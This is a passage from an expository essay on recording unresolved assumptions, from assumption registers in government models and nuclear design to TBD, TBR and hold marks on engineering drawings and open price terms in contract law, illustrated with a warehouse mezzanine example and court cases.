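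A register row for the elasticity, listing every place that used it, would have put 1.4 and 1.8 side by side. But an internal department paper, probably from January 2012, had already warned that a stronger link between growth and demand would require loans too large for bidders to deliver. The department had written down the assumption and what would happen if it was wrong, and it went ahead with the competition anyway. It seems to have most needed an owner for the assumption. Atkins, its technical adviser, also raised concerns about the loans at least three times, but the inquiry found that following them up wasn't Atkins's job. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) lists unclear roles and inadequate quality assurance among the causes.

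No log would have prevented everything that went wrong. Officials also departed from the published method when they set the loans, then gave the minister a paper that presented First's loan as the model's output.

In October 2012 the heads of the civil service asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments check their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) made eight recommendations. One was that every model should have a single senior person responsible for it, who confirms that the people using its results understand its major assumptions. Another was that departments should openly admit when they don't have time to check an important model properly.

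The review led to *The AQuA Book*, a handbook for government analysts now in its second edition (Government Analysis Function, 2025). Under the handbook, an assumptions log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. "Should" here means that analysts comply or explain why they haven't. Decisions go in a separate log.

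A companion template, Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, is still a draft. Its 17 fields include, for each assumption, the other assumptions it depends on, the exact line of code that uses it, a range around its value, and its next review date. The template has spaces for reviewers but none for the person who made the assumption, whereas the handbook's definition covers who made and approved each assumption but leaves out what depends on it. An analyst who wanted a row like the mezzanine's would have to combine the template with the handbook's definition.

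### Unverified assumptions in nuclear design

NQA-1, a nuclear quality standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), requires the records of each design analysis to include the design inputs and their sources, as well as the assumptions, with an indication of those that "must be verified as the design proceeds". This wording is the same in the 2008, 2009 and 2017 versions, according to a comparison by EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy. The records must also let a qualified person check the analysis without going back to its author, which would be a good test for an entry in any assumption register.

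Somebody other than the original designer then has to verify the design, normally before the organisation releases it for purchasing, manufacture, construction or use by another design team. Where that isn't possible, for instance because data are missing, the organisation can release the design early but must identify and control the unverified portion. It must finish the verification before anyone relies on the part to function.

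An open assumption therefore doesn't automatically block a release. The rule concerns design verification, and assumptions come into it through the design review, where reviewers have to ask whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the designers have identified those that need another check once the detailed design is complete. If the mezzanine came under NQA-1, its steel could go to the workshop with the load still unconfirmed, as long as everyone could see which parts were affected, but nobody could store tiles on the platform until the verification was complete. The clause doesn't specify how to control the unverified portion, and hold marks on drawings are one way to do it.

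The early-release exception will also come under pressure. In Quebec the workshop wanted drawings, and the commissioners thought its demands had helped to prevent the recalculation. Under a rule like NQA-1's, the company could still have sent the drawings, but it would have had to mark the assumed weight as unverified and confirm or correct it before the steel had to support itself.

### Assumptions with a price

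A consultant's assumptions often appear in a statement of work, the part of a contract that sets out what the consultant will do for the fee. The mezzanine engineer might write that the fee covers one design for a live load of up to 125 psf and that the client will confirm the load by 20 February. If the client then asks for 250 psf, the engineer can charge for the redesign.

The same figure now does two jobs. In the register it reminds somebody to find out the load, and in the statement of work it settles who pays for the extra design work if the load is higher. The second job can undermine the first. An engineer who earns more when the assumption fails has less reason to chase the answer, and may be tempted to add a few more assumptions of the same kind. A sensible client reads the list as part of the price. (Whether such a clause would also protect the engineer if the floor collapsed is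 a separate question of liability.)

Financial models list their assumptions in an input sheet or an accompanying record, and contracts can make payments depend on whether those assumptions hold. The West Coast rail franchise, for example, adjusted some payments according to how economic growth compared with a forecast written into the contract. The parties had therefore agreed in advance how to share the cost of a wrong forecast.

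First's bid came with a record of assumptions too. One entry concerned what the Laidlaw Inquiry calls an overlay. The record described the overlay briefly and didn't identify its significance, so Atkins discovered how much it mattered only after delivering its preliminary view of the risks. Atkins then recommended a further adjustment to the bid's figures. The inquiry declined to blame Atkins, which had to use its judgement about which assumptions to examine first. A column for each assumption's effect on the result would have helped, though a bidder that wants to win has little reason to fill it in candidly.

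In property valuation, an ordinary assumption is something the valuer accepts without checking, for example that the ground isn't contaminated. A *special assumption* is usually one that everyone involved knows to be untrue on the valuation date. A bank may want to know what a half-built warehouse would be worth if it were finished, or what an occupied one would sell for if it were empty. There's nothing to confirm, so a special assumption needs no deadline and nobody assigned to follow it up. It does have to stay attached to the figure, because a reader who sees only "£2 million" could mistake the value of the finished warehouse for its value today.

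### Ranking the entries

A register with a few hundred rows mixes critical assumptions, such as the floor load, with minor ones, such as the colour of the guardrails. RAND, an American research organisation, developed a way to sort such lists while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) applies two tests. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar's later book of the same title calls assumptions that pass both tests "load-bearing" and "vulnerable".

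| Mezzanine assumption | Would the design change if it were false? | Could it plausibly fail? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live load is 125 psf | Yes, almost all of it | Yes, since nobody has named the goods | Settle it first |
| The platform will stay indoors | Yes, it would need a wind load | Hardly | Record it and move on |
| The guardrails will be grey | No | Yes | Leave it out |

The period matters because almost any assumption eventually fails. An engineer who looks 20 years ahead, rather than only to opening day, has to consider the next tenant's goods as well as this owner's.

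The other three steps deal with the assumptions that pass both tests. Planners define *signposts*, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more likely to fail. They choose *shaping actions* to influence whether it fails, and *hedging actions* to prepare in case it does. For the mezzanine, a signpost could be the warehouse owner signing up a tile supplier. Putting up a load-limit sign would be a shaping action. A good hedging action would be to make the footings strong enough for 250 psf now, since footings are much harder to replace later than floor panels.

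Dewar and colleagues' examples show that an assumption's importance in this sense has little to do with how grand it sounds. The Army assumed it would fight alongside the forces of other countries, and had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing to do so. But its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone in some war, so the assumption wasn't important. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would work well enough to matter in battle, and this assumption was important because the whole concept depended on it.

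### Evidence and objections

The evidence that registers improve results is thin. Nobody seems to have compared similar projects with and without one. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works, and that following a single plan over the years can't either without a competing plan for comparison. They instead judge their method by whether planners find it useful, and they call it a success on that measure. But they developed the method themselves, and people can find a method useful without making better plans.

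The Quebec and West Coast franchise cases show that untracked assumptions can do great damage, but they are weaker evidence than they look because inquiries study failures, not projects where an assumed weight turned out to be about right.

Inspections of American nuclear plants are more informative, because the inspectors weren't investigating an accident. A 1974 standard already required designers to document their inputs and record their work in enough detail for others to verify it. Ten years later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported in *Information Notice No. 84-54* (1984) that its inspectors commonly found gaps in those records. Designers at one plant had judged that openings in certain walls were too small to affect how the walls shared their loads, but left no evidence of how they reached that view. Elsewhere, the pressure settings that protected a set of pumps came from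 an informal handwritten sketch that left out relevant factors.

These findings show that requiring records doesn't guarantee that people keep them, and that reconstructing the reasoning later takes work, since some plants had to produce the missing analyses. But the NRC also wrote that the problems mainly concerned missing or outdated calculations rather than the designs themselves, so most of the unrecorded judgements may well have been right.

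The main argument for registers is therefore that they take little time. A short list takes a few hours to keep, so it is worth keeping even if it only occasionally catches a serious error. This argument weakens as the list grows, which is a good reason to rank the entries.

A register can hold only the assumptions that somebody noticed, and these may be the less dangerous ones. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's plan, 15 explicit in the documents and eight implicit. They published nine of the 23 as examples and considered only the implicit ones among those nine arguably important. Best Practice and Impact warns that leaving out an important assumption can drastically affect the results "without anybody realising it".

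To find missing assumptions, Dewar and colleagues suggest going through the choices in a plan and asking what would have to be true for each one to make sense. Choosing a size for the mezzanine's footings, for instance, means assuming something about the ground under the warehouse, whether or not the engineer thought about it. A second reader also helps, which is one reason for NQA-1's independent verifier. The contractor who sent RFI 7 was in effect a second reader, because he was trying to use the drawing. None of this can show that a list is complete, as Dewar and colleagues admit, but they expect the list to improve each time planners repeat the exercise.

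Registers also go out of date. The West Coast model used a growth forecast from March 2011, but the contract used one from March 2012. The difference had only a slight effect on the loans, but nobody had reconciled the two. Best Practice and Impact recommends keeping the log in the same version-controlled store as the code, so that there is only one current copy and every change is recorded. Tying each check to an event, such as issuing a drawing, probably does more to keep a register current, because people can postpone a review date indefinitely but have to issue the drawing eventually.

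Even an up-to-date register doesn't help someone who sees only the result. A research organisation told the Macpherson review that users needed to know how uncertain its forecasts were, but that some wanted only a single figure. Writing the entry number next to the value, as in "125 psf (A3)", at least lets the reader look up the assumption in the register.

The hardest objection to answer is that a register can turn into a list of disclaimers. An engineer who fears blame can write down everything that might be wrong, then point to the list when something is. The warehouse owner is unlikely to read 200 entries and may miss the one about the floor load. It helps to rank the entries and have each one signed off by someone who would suffer if it were false. The register's fields also make padding harder. An entry like "Client to verify all loads" is missing a figure, a deadline and a note of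 what depends on it, so whoever keeps the register can send it back until those are filled in.

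## TBD, TBR and hold marks in specifications and drawings

Suppose it is 20 February, drawing S-201 is due to the contractor, and the warehouse owner still hasn't told the engineer what the mezzanine will hold. The contractor will probably never open the assumption register, so the engineer has to mark the drawing itself. Engineers have three marks, TBD, TBR and hold, and each lets the next person do something different.

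*TBD*, "to be determined", takes the place of a missing value. *TBR*, "to be resolved", follows a value that somebody has chosen but not confirmed, so other people can use it with care. A *hold* means nobody may use the marked part until someone supplies the missing information.

| Mark | On drawing S-201 | What the contractor can do |
|---|---|---|
| TBD | "Floor live load: TBD-01" | Price the stairs and guardrails, but not the floor panels |
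| TBR | "Floor live load: 125 psf (TBR-01)" | Price the panels for 125 psf and warn the owner that the price may rise |
| Hold | A line drawn around the floor framing, labelled "HOLD 1: live load not confirmed, do not fabricate" | Build anything outside the line |

TBD and TBR describe what the engineer knows, whereas a hold limits what other people may do. The engineer can therefore combine a TBR with a hold, writing "125 psf (TBR-01)" so the contractor can price the work and adding the hold so nobody cuts steel. That is probably the best choice for this mezzanine.

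The abbreviations vary. NASA's software handbook page *Incomplete, Missing, Or Unclear Software Requirements* expands TBR as "to be reviewed" and also lists TBC, "to be confirmed". Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan use "TBXs" for TBDs and TBRs together in *System Requirements Definition*.

Numbers like the 01 in TBR-01 let people look up a mark in a list. *A Guide to Managing Programs Using Predictive Measures* (2021), from the American defence industry association NDIA, gives two examples from spacecraft. In one, a module has to vent gas during ascent at a rate marked TBD-ESA-044, because the engineers know they need a vent but not how fast it must work. In the other, a sensor has to see 2π steradians, or half of all directions, and the mark TBR-ESA-093 shows that the engineers need more analysis or a prototype to confirm this figure.

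### NASA's preference for an estimate

NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist in Appendix C of its Systems Engineering Handbook, advises engineers to use as few TBDs as possible. NASA prefers a best estimate marked TBR, with the rationale, the action that will remove the mark, the person responsible and a deadline. The mezzanine's load would look like this:

| Field | TBR-01 |
|---|---|
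| Requirement | The floor shall support a live load of 125 psf (TBR-01) |
| Rationale | Code minimum for light storage. The brief gives no load |
| Action to remove the mark | Get a written description of the goods from the warehouse owner |
| Person responsible | The project engineer, by name |
| Deadline | 12 March, the last day for ordering floor panels |

A row in an assumption register has much the same fields, plus a list of what depends on the value. NASA also tells engineers to keep a complete list of open TBDs and TBRs with the requirements.

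An estimate is better than "TBD" mainly because it lets other people keep working. With "125 psf (TBR-01)" on the drawing, they can size the beams and footings and work out a cost. An estimate also gives people something to correct. A warehouse owner who reads "125 psf, light storage" may reply that the building will store ceramic tiles, which aren't light.

People copy a number onward more easily than a blank. A program that sizes beams will reject "TBD" but accept 125, and its input box probably has no room for "(TBR-01)". The program then produces a list of steel sizes with no mark to show that they depend on an estimate, even if the person who typed in the number was careful. The assumed weight of the Quebec Bridge likewise became final by default.

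NDIA advises teams to track TBDs separately from TBRs because TBDs generally carry the higher risk. That seems right early in a project, when a missing value can hold up everything that depends on it. Later, TBRs may be riskier, because if everyone ignores one, the contractor builds to the provisional value instead of stopping as they would at a TBD.

NASA's preference therefore works best where the mark and the number stay together, as in a requirements database that exports both, and less well in spreadsheets and paper drawings. Having to write a rationale also helps an engineer decide whether to give an estimate at all, since one who can't explain why the load should be 125 rather than 250 doesn't really have a best estimate. The rationale for TBR-01 barely passes this test, because it explains where 125 came from but not why anyone expects light goods.

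The engineer could also use a cautious estimate instead of the most likely one. Designing for "250 psf (TBR-01)" would cost more, but if someone later dropped the mark, the owner would probably get a platform stronger than necessary.

### What counts as a complete specification

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, set a stricter rule for software. Under its standard 830 (IEEE, 1998), a specification containing the phrase "to be determined" is not complete. The standard allows the occasional necessary TBD, but writers should explain why the answer isn't known, what must happen to remove the TBD, who is responsible and by when. NASA asks for almost the same information, plus an estimate.

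IEEE also accepts that writers can't settle every detail at the start of a project, such as the layout of every screen in a program. They can issue a specification with TBDs in it, but they should write down as much as they know and note that the specification is incomplete.

The rule doesn't mention TBRs, so a writer can satisfy it by replacing "TBD" with "125 psf (TBR)", or even with a bare "125 psf". The same standard requires every specification to be correct, but states that no tool or procedure can ensure this. Anyone can search a document for "TBD" in seconds, but checking the 125 psf figure means asking the warehouse owner.

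IEEE has since withdrawn standard 830 and replaced it with standard 29148, which it publishes jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC. The first edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), lists IEEE 830 among its source documents. *Stakeholder Requirements Definition*, by Faisandier, Roedler and colleagues, adapts that edition's criteria and treats a set of requirements as complete only if it has no TBDs, TBRs or "to be specified" clauses. A set that contains a marked estimate therefore no longer counts as complete, although it still does if the estimate is unmarked.

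The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), still has a clause on the characteristics of a set of requirements. Its foreword attributes the changes to revisions of two related standards, so the strict definition has probably survived.

A team can follow both this definition and NASA's advice if it uses TBRs while drafting and clears them before final approval.

### Counting open marks

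Because the marks are easy to find, managers count them to judge how ready a project is. NDIA describes a "burn-down" plot, which compares the number of marks still open over time with the number planned. Under this plan, the number of TBDs should be close to zero at the preliminary design review, where reviewers judge whether the chosen design can meet the requirements. The number of TBRs should be close to zero at the critical design review, where they judge whether the design is detailed enough to build.

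The invented figures below show why it helps to count the two marks separately.

| | Start of project | Preliminary design review | Critical design review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open TBDs | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Open TBRs | 25 | 55 | 3 |
| Total | 65 | 57 | 3 |

By the preliminary review, the team has removed nearly all its TBDs, as planned. But the total number of unsettled values has fallen by only eight, so the team has probably replaced most of its blanks with estimates. That is progress if the team has reasons for its estimates. A manager who saw only the first row would think the team had settled 38 values.

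A count also gives every gap equal weight. NDIA notes that one mark in the requirements for a whole system can create many more in the requirements for its parts. If the mezzanine's live load is TBD, then so are the sizes of the beams, columns, bolts, footings and panels. All six marks depend on one value that the owner could supply in a phone call, while six unrelated gaps would need six answers. NDIA therefore suggests tracking system-level marks separately, and has reviewers ask whether the team has ranked its open marks by importance. A percentage doesn't solve the problem, because a team may not know its total number of requirements until it has resolved the marks.

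NASA treats more than 10 TBDs, TBCs and TBRs in one software requirements document as a sign of insufficient detail. Another warning sign is an estimate of more than 50 lines of code per detailed requirement. NASA calls these benchmarks "data-driven" but doesn't cite the data. The limit of 10 also applies regardless of document length, so it makes more sense as a reason to look closely at a document than as a pass/fail test.

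*Automated analysis of requirement specifications*, by Wilson, Rosenberg and Hyatt, describes a tool that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center developed to assess requirements written in ordinary language. It judges a document's quality by counting certain expressions. A tool of this kind can check thousands of pages for open marks, but it can't determine whether an unmarked value, such as 125, came from the owner or from a guess.

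A review is a *release gate* when others can't rely on the work until the work passes. NASA (2023) requires its staff to follow its systems engineering rules, and sets separate entrance and success criteria for each review. A team can check the entrance criteria before the reviewers meet to see whether it is ready.

A strict gate allows no open marks. *Software Requirements Specification*, a sample checklist for reviewers, is more lenient and only asks whether the team has documented its TBDs as action items and scheduled their completion. *Characteristics of Excellent Requirements* advises developers to resolve all TBDs in a portion of the requirements before building that portion.

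The rule about portions seems the most sensible, because it stops only the work that a wrong value could spoil. On the mezzanine, the contractor could make the guardrails while the floor load was still open. A strict gate would stop the guardrails too and pressure the engineer to remove the last mark. The lenient gate has the opposite weakness, since a team can keep rescheduling an action item.

### Hold clouds and hold lists

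Holds let a team divide a drawing in this way. They are common on piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show the vessels, pipes, valves and instruments of a process plant. Suppose the supplier of a pump hasn't confirmed the size of its outlet, so the engineer can't choose the size of the connecting pipe. The engineer draws a wavy line, called a cloud, around the pump and the pipe and labels it "HOLD 3". Everyone can carry on with the rest of the diagram. The label is necessary because a plain cloud usually means something has changed since the last version of the drawing.

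The hold list, in the drawing's notes or a separate document, explains each numbered hold. A useful entry gives the reason for the hold, the drawings it affects, the person who can lift it and the expected date. For the mezzanine, the entry might read "HOLD 1: floor live load, awaiting owner's description of goods, drawings S-101 and S-201, project engineer, 12 March". When the description arrives, the engineer revises the design if necessary, removes the clouds and reissues the drawings.

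The list of affected drawings matters because a cloud puts a hold only on the work inside it. Suppose the mezzanine's footings are on a separate drawing, S-101. Like the beams, they depend on the floor load, and the contractor builds them first. If the engineer put a cloud on S-201 but forgot S-101, the contractor could pour footings for 125 psf while obeying the hold on the beams.

A hold is also more disruptive than a TBR because it stops the work inside the cloud. If an engineer puts holds on everything uncertain, the contractor will learn to ignore them, or at least to call and ask which ones are serious. Holds make most sense where a mistake would be expensive to undo, as with concrete and cut steel.

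### Marks that stay too long or vanish too early

Some marks remain after the review that should have cleared them. The MSE Project Office, which was planning a large telescope in Hawaii, had a separate list of the TBCs and TBDs in one of its requirements documents. According to the notes on the list, the TBCs could have several origins, including actions left over from the system's conceptual design review and unconfirmed higher-level requirements. In the second case, a team can't settle the value alone, because it depends on a number in another document.

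Readers get used to old marks and can misread them. If "125 psf (TBR-01)" has been on the drawing for three versions, a new engineer may assume somebody confirmed the load long ago and forgot to delete the mark. A deadline tied to an event helps, as it does in a register, but only if missing the deadline has a consequence. For example, an overdue TBR could automatically become a hold, so that the contractor can't order panels after 12 March without an answer.

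The opposite failure, deleting a mark without resolving it, is harder to detect. A team with 12 open marks and a limit of 10 can pass by deleting two. If the engineer changes "125 psf (TBR-01)" to "125 psf", the drawing looks more finished, although nobody has learned anything about the goods. This needn't be dishonest, because after a month of working with 125 the engineer may have come to believe it.

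Vague wording also lowers the TBD count. "The floor shall have adequate strength for storage" avoids a TBD without giving a number, and NASA lists "adequate" as an unverifiable term. A team can also delete the whole requirement. NDIA advises reviewers to ask whether a project's completeness figures have improved because unfinished items were removed.

Numbered marks offer some protection if the team has to record how it closed each one. Katz and colleagues recommend recording a rationale for each requirement, including the source of its numbers, and the same field can hold the evidence for removing a mark. A reviewer can check an entry such as "TBR-01 closed 10 March: 250 psf, owner's reply to RFI 7" against the reply. If the entry reads "TBR-01 closed 9 March: 125 psf, engineering judgement", the reviewer should check the figure with the warehouse owner.

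## Blanks and square brackets in legal drafts

Lawyers who draft contracts also mark gaps, mostly with square brackets, which are as easy to delete as an engineer's "(TBR-01)". But a contract can take effect with a gap still in it. If the parties later have a dispute, a court may supply the missing term or decide that they never had a contract.

### One clause on its way to signature

Suppose the warehouse owner decides to buy ceramic tiles from one manufacturer for two years, and the manufacturer's lawyer writes the first draft of the contract. The lawyer can mark unfinished text in three common ways. Blank square brackets, often with a bullet inside, stand for a fact the drafter doesn't have. Brackets around words mean one side has proposed the wording and the other hasn't accepted it. A "note to draft" is a question or comment to the client or the other side, next to the wording it concerns.

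The price clause might develop like this, with invented figures:

| Version | Clause 4 |
|---|---|
| First draft, by the manufacturer's lawyer | The Buyer shall pay $[●] per pallet[, excluding delivery]. [Note to draft: Manufacturer to supply current price.] |
| Second draft, after the manufacturer replies | The Buyer shall pay $640 per pallet[, excluding delivery]. [Note to Buyer: please confirm that you will collect.] |
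| Third draft, by the owner's lawyer | The Buyer shall pay $640 per pallet [excluding] [including] delivery in the first year. [The parties shall agree the price for the second year by 1 December.] |
| Signed contract | The Buyer shall pay $640 per pallet including delivery in the first year. In the second year the price shall change in line with the national price index for ceramic tiles. |

The bullet was easy to replace because the manufacturer knew its own price. Nobody could look up who should pay for delivery, because the two companies hadn't decided. That kind of bracket marks an unfinished negotiation, whereas TBD and TBR usually mark a fact that someone still has to find or confirm.

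Lawyers don't distinguish these meanings very well. "$[640]" could be a price the manufacturer hasn't checked or one the owner hasn't accepted, and the reader could tell which only from a note or a covering email. Coda's *legal drafting checklist* advises drafters to search for "[" and "]" before finishing, and to complete or remove the brackets.

### Brackets between governments

In treaty negotiations, brackets mark wording that states have not all accepted. A draft might read "Each Party [shall] [should] report its emissions [every year] [every two years]", which allows four possible sentences. The choice between "shall" and "should" matters because only "shall" normally creates a legal duty.

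Negotiators remove brackets by bargaining, and the result may match neither of the original options. Drafts of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change had competing limits for global warming, including 1.5 °C and "well below 2 °C". Under the final text, countries aim to hold warming well below 2 °C while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

Some disputed wording never gets settled. The members of the UN climate convention have worked under draft rules of procedure since the 1990s, but they have never agreed on the voting rule, so they leave it out and take decisions by consensus. No court can give them a reasonable voting rule, as a court might supply a missing term for companies that sign an unfinished contract.

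### When the law supplies a price

Companies sometimes leave a price open on purpose, because they want a long contract and can't predict the market. In the United States, such contracts fall under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted with some variations. Its section 2-204 allows a contract to sell goods to have open terms if the parties intended to make a contract and there is a reasonably certain basis for a remedy.

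Section 2-305 deals with price, and the New York State Senate's *Open Price Term* gives New York's version. If the parties intend to be bound, the buyer owes a reasonable price at the time of delivery in three situations:

- The contract has no price.
- The parties left the price to be agreed and then failed to agree.
- The price depends on a market or other standard that a third party was supposed to set or record, and the third party didn't.

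If the parties intended not to be bound without a price, there is no contract. The buyer then has to return the goods, or pay their reasonable value if that's impossible, and the seller has to refund any money paid.

The tile companies could therefore have signed the third draft's sentence about the second year with little risk in New York, as long as both meant to commit for two years. A missing quantity would have been riskier, because the code generally limits enforcement to the quantity in the written contract, and nobody could have learned from a market how many pallets the owner wanted.

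English judges were stricter at first. In *May & Butcher Ltd v The King (Note)* (1934), a report of a 1929 House of Lords decision, a firm of contractors had arranged to buy all the tents that the government's Disposals Board had to sell up to March 1923. The two sides were to agree the price from time to time, but they failed to do so. The contractors pointed to the Sale of Goods Act, under which a buyer pays a reasonable price if the contract doesn't determine one. Viscount Dunedin replied that the Act applied when a contract was silent on price, and "here there is no silence", because the parties had provided for a future agreement. A court that set the price would contradict what they had signed.

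Oddly, this reasoning means that two companies may have a contract if they forget about the price, but may not if they mark it as still to be agreed.

Later judges softened the rule. In *Foley v Classique Coaches* (1934), a coach company bought land and promised to buy all its petrol from the sellers at a price to be agreed. The court held that the company had to pay a reasonable price if the two sides couldn't agree. They had already traded petrol under the contract, the promise had helped persuade the sellers to part with the land, and an arbitrator could settle disputes.

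### An open price for orange pulp

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *KSY Juice Blends UK Limited v Citrosuco GMBH* (2025) is the most useful recent account of the English rule. KSY had agreed to supply Citrosuco for three years with wesos, an orange pulp extract used in soft drinks. Citrosuco would pay for 1,200 tonnes a year at €1,600 per tonne, but the real price for 400 of those tonnes was €1,350. For the other 800, the contract provided for an "open price to be fixed" by December of the previous year.

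If the real price was below €1,600, KSY would make up the difference with extra wesos, which the contract called "free trucks". For example, at a price of €1,400 for the 800 tonnes, Citrosuco would still pay €1.28 million (800 × €1,600), but KSY would have to deliver about 914 tonnes. The blank therefore affected only how much extra wesos Citrosuco got, since the yearly payment and the minimum delivery didn't depend on it.

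By late 2018 Citrosuco needed less wesos, and the contract had become a bad bargain for it. The companies never agreed a price for the 800 tonnes in any year. KSY ended the contract in September 2020 and sued. The trial judge held that the part of the contract covering the 800 tonnes wasn't binding. Wesos had no published price, and he thought an express plan to agree a price left each company free to pursue its own interests.

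The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Lord Justice Zacaroli's judgment turns on two questions:

1. Did the parties mean to be bound even if they never agreed on the missing term, or did each remain free to refuse?
2. Is there an objective standard that a court can use to supply the term?

The answer to the first question was fairly clear, because the companies had fixed the length of the contract, the payments and the minimum deliveries, and under an earlier contract they had left prices open and later agreed them. The second was harder, but Citrosuco's expert accepted that buyers commonly paid about 70% of the price of frozen concentrated orange juice for wesos. Frozen concentrated orange juice does have an open market, so the court could work out a reasonable price for wesos. The UK Supreme Court refused Citrosuco permission for a further appeal in September 2025, according to its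 case summary, *KSY Juice Blends UK Limited (Respondent) v Citrosuco GmbH (Appellant)*.

Zacaroli contrasted this with a 2018 case in which one side had an option to provide services for four years and then for a further period to be reasonably agreed. The option to extend failed because there is no going rate for a length of time. One side may reasonably want six months and the other five years.

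### Rent "to be agreed upon"

*Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen, Inc. v. Schumacher* (New York Court of Appeals, 1981) is an example of the second outcome, in which the agreement fails. A landlord had let a shop for five years at a rent that rose from $500 to $650 a month. The tenant could renew for another five years "at annual rentals to be agreed upon". When the tenant gave notice of renewal, the landlord asked for at least $900 a month. An appraiser hired by the tenant put the fair market rent at $545.41.

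Judge Fuchsberg held that the tenant had no enforceable right to renew. The lease contained no formula for the rent and no reference to a fair or reasonable one, so a court that chose a figure would be imposing a bargain the landlord had never made. The commercial code's rules on open terms didn't apply, because they cover only goods. Fuchsberg added that the lease didn't need to state a rent if it gave a method of calculating one or an outside standard, such as a consumer price index.

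Judge Jasen disagreed and would have let a court set a reasonable rent so the tenant could keep the renewal. Fuchsberg's opinion lists six other states with decisions that support the court's position and five with decisions against it. Jasen's view seems fairer to the tenant, since a right to renew is worth little if the landlord can defeat it by naming an impossible rent. The advantage of Fuchsberg's rule is that landlords and tenants can tell from the lease itself whether they are bound.

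Small changes in wording can reverse the result. In *Northrup v. Hushard*, another New York case, the lease allowed renewal at a "reasonable market value price", and the court found this definite enough. In *Subcarrier Communications, Inc. v Satra Realty, LLC*, the lease set a rent of $1,200 a year for the first five years and didn't mention rent for the renewals. The judges remarked that a rent "to be agreed upon in the future" would have made the renewal void, but they distinguished that from a lease that was merely silent. So Dunedin's odd distinction between silence and an open mark also applies to New York leases.

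### Marks left in signed documents

A leftover bracket can change the effect of the words inside it. In *Imperial Chemical Industries Ltd v Merit Merrell Technology Ltd* (High Court, 2015), a contractor building part of a paint factory had signed nearly 400 pages of contract documents. The documents named two different bodies that could appoint an adjudicator, who gives quick rulings on building disputes. One document named the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators. An appendix, which took priority over it, named the "[Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors]", in square brackets.

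The Institute of Arbitrators made the appointment, and the contractor challenged it, arguing that the judge should ignore the brackets. Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart decided the point mainly on the ground that a later amendment had displaced the appendix. Even if the appendix did apply, he wrote, the surveyors' body was only a default in case no other document named one, because drafters commonly bracket words that are provisional or need more discussion. Without the brackets, the contractor would have been on "unshakeable ground". Jackson (2016), in *Contract details*, uses the case to warn against putting contracts together in a hurry.

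Courts occasionally fill a blank with an exact number. Maitland Chambers' *Westvilla Properties Ltd v Dow Properties Ltd* (2010) summarises an English dispute over the sale of a building. The seller was to lease back the upper floors and maintain the building, and the buyer was to pay a share of the cost, but the draft lease attached to the contract left the percentage blank. It also referred to two plans that nobody had attached. The judge treated the plans in the auction documents as if they had been attached and set the buyer's share at 36%, because the other possibilities would have made no sense to a reasonable person who knew what the parties knew. Courts can rarely do this, according to the summary.

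A document can have so many unfinished parts that people doubt whether it was ever final. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Eagle Force Holdings, LLC v. Campbell* (2018) concerned Stanley Campbell, who had developed medical software, and Richard Kay, an investor who was to get half the business. In August 2014 they met without their lawyers and signed an agreement marked "Draft" on its first page. The date was blank, and only one of the many schedules was complete. One schedule, which should have described an employee bonus plan, contained only the instruction "[Also describe SARS Plan]". Both sides later accepted that no such plan existed.

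Nine days before the signing, Campbell's lawyer had also put brackets around a promise that certain employees had given up their bonus rights, adding that Campbell couldn't guarantee it. The signed version still stated that the employees had given binding releases. The trial court found no evidence that either man had even approached the employees.

The Delaware Supreme Court held that the terms were definite enough despite the blanks, but sent the case back to decide whether Kay and Campbell had meant to be bound. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Eagle Force Holdings, LLC v. Campbell* (2019) found that Kay's side hadn't proved that they had. Vice Chancellor Montgomery-Reeves believed Campbell's evidence that he had signed only to acknowledge receipt of the drafts, and thought the draft mark and the blanks supported him. Kay had also shown colleagues a copy with the corner marked "DRAFT"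 torn off. She called the case "highly unusual", since signatures normally settle whether the parties meant to be bound. The blanks probably wouldn't have been enough without the men's quarrels and Kay's torn page.

People also fill blanks after signing, and the result depends on what the signer had allowed. In 1928, the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld an agreement in which a property agent had added the name of a buyer's wife, because the parties had left a space for it. By contrast, in *Cotharin v. Davis* (1885), a District of Columbia court called it a "plain fraud" to leave a blank and fill it later to hide the size of the signer's obligation.

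### A blank or a wrong figure

Suppose a typist had mistyped the tile price in the signed contract as $460 instead of $640. A court can correct an obvious mistake in a contract if the right correction is also obvious, as in the Westvilla case. But $460 looks like an ordinary price, so the error would not be obvious from the contract. The manufacturer would have to prove from emails and earlier drafts that both sides had meant $640, and would otherwise probably have to accept $460. In New York, if the price had been left blank and both sides had meant to be bound, the manufacturer could have claimed a reasonable price without proving a mistake.

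Engineers can't rely on a rule like that. No public rule establishes afterwards what floor load a contractor should have used when none was specified, because the building code sets only a minimum. A court can also correct a price years later by ordering one company to pay the other, but a wrong floor load is harder to correct once the beams are in place.

The shop lease shows the limits of the lawyers' advantage, because a wrong figure would have been much better for the tenant than no figure. If the lease had fixed the renewal rent at $650, the tenant would have paid $104.59 a month more than the appraiser's figure, or about $6,275 over five years, but would have kept the shop. Because the lease left the rent to be agreed, the tenant lost the right to renew.

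A blank also helps a party that wants to get out of the deal. The landlord wanted a higher rent and Citrosuco wanted less wesos, and each could argue that the open term meant there was no binding agreement. KSY won, but only after a four-day trial and an appeal, nearly five years after it had ended the contract.

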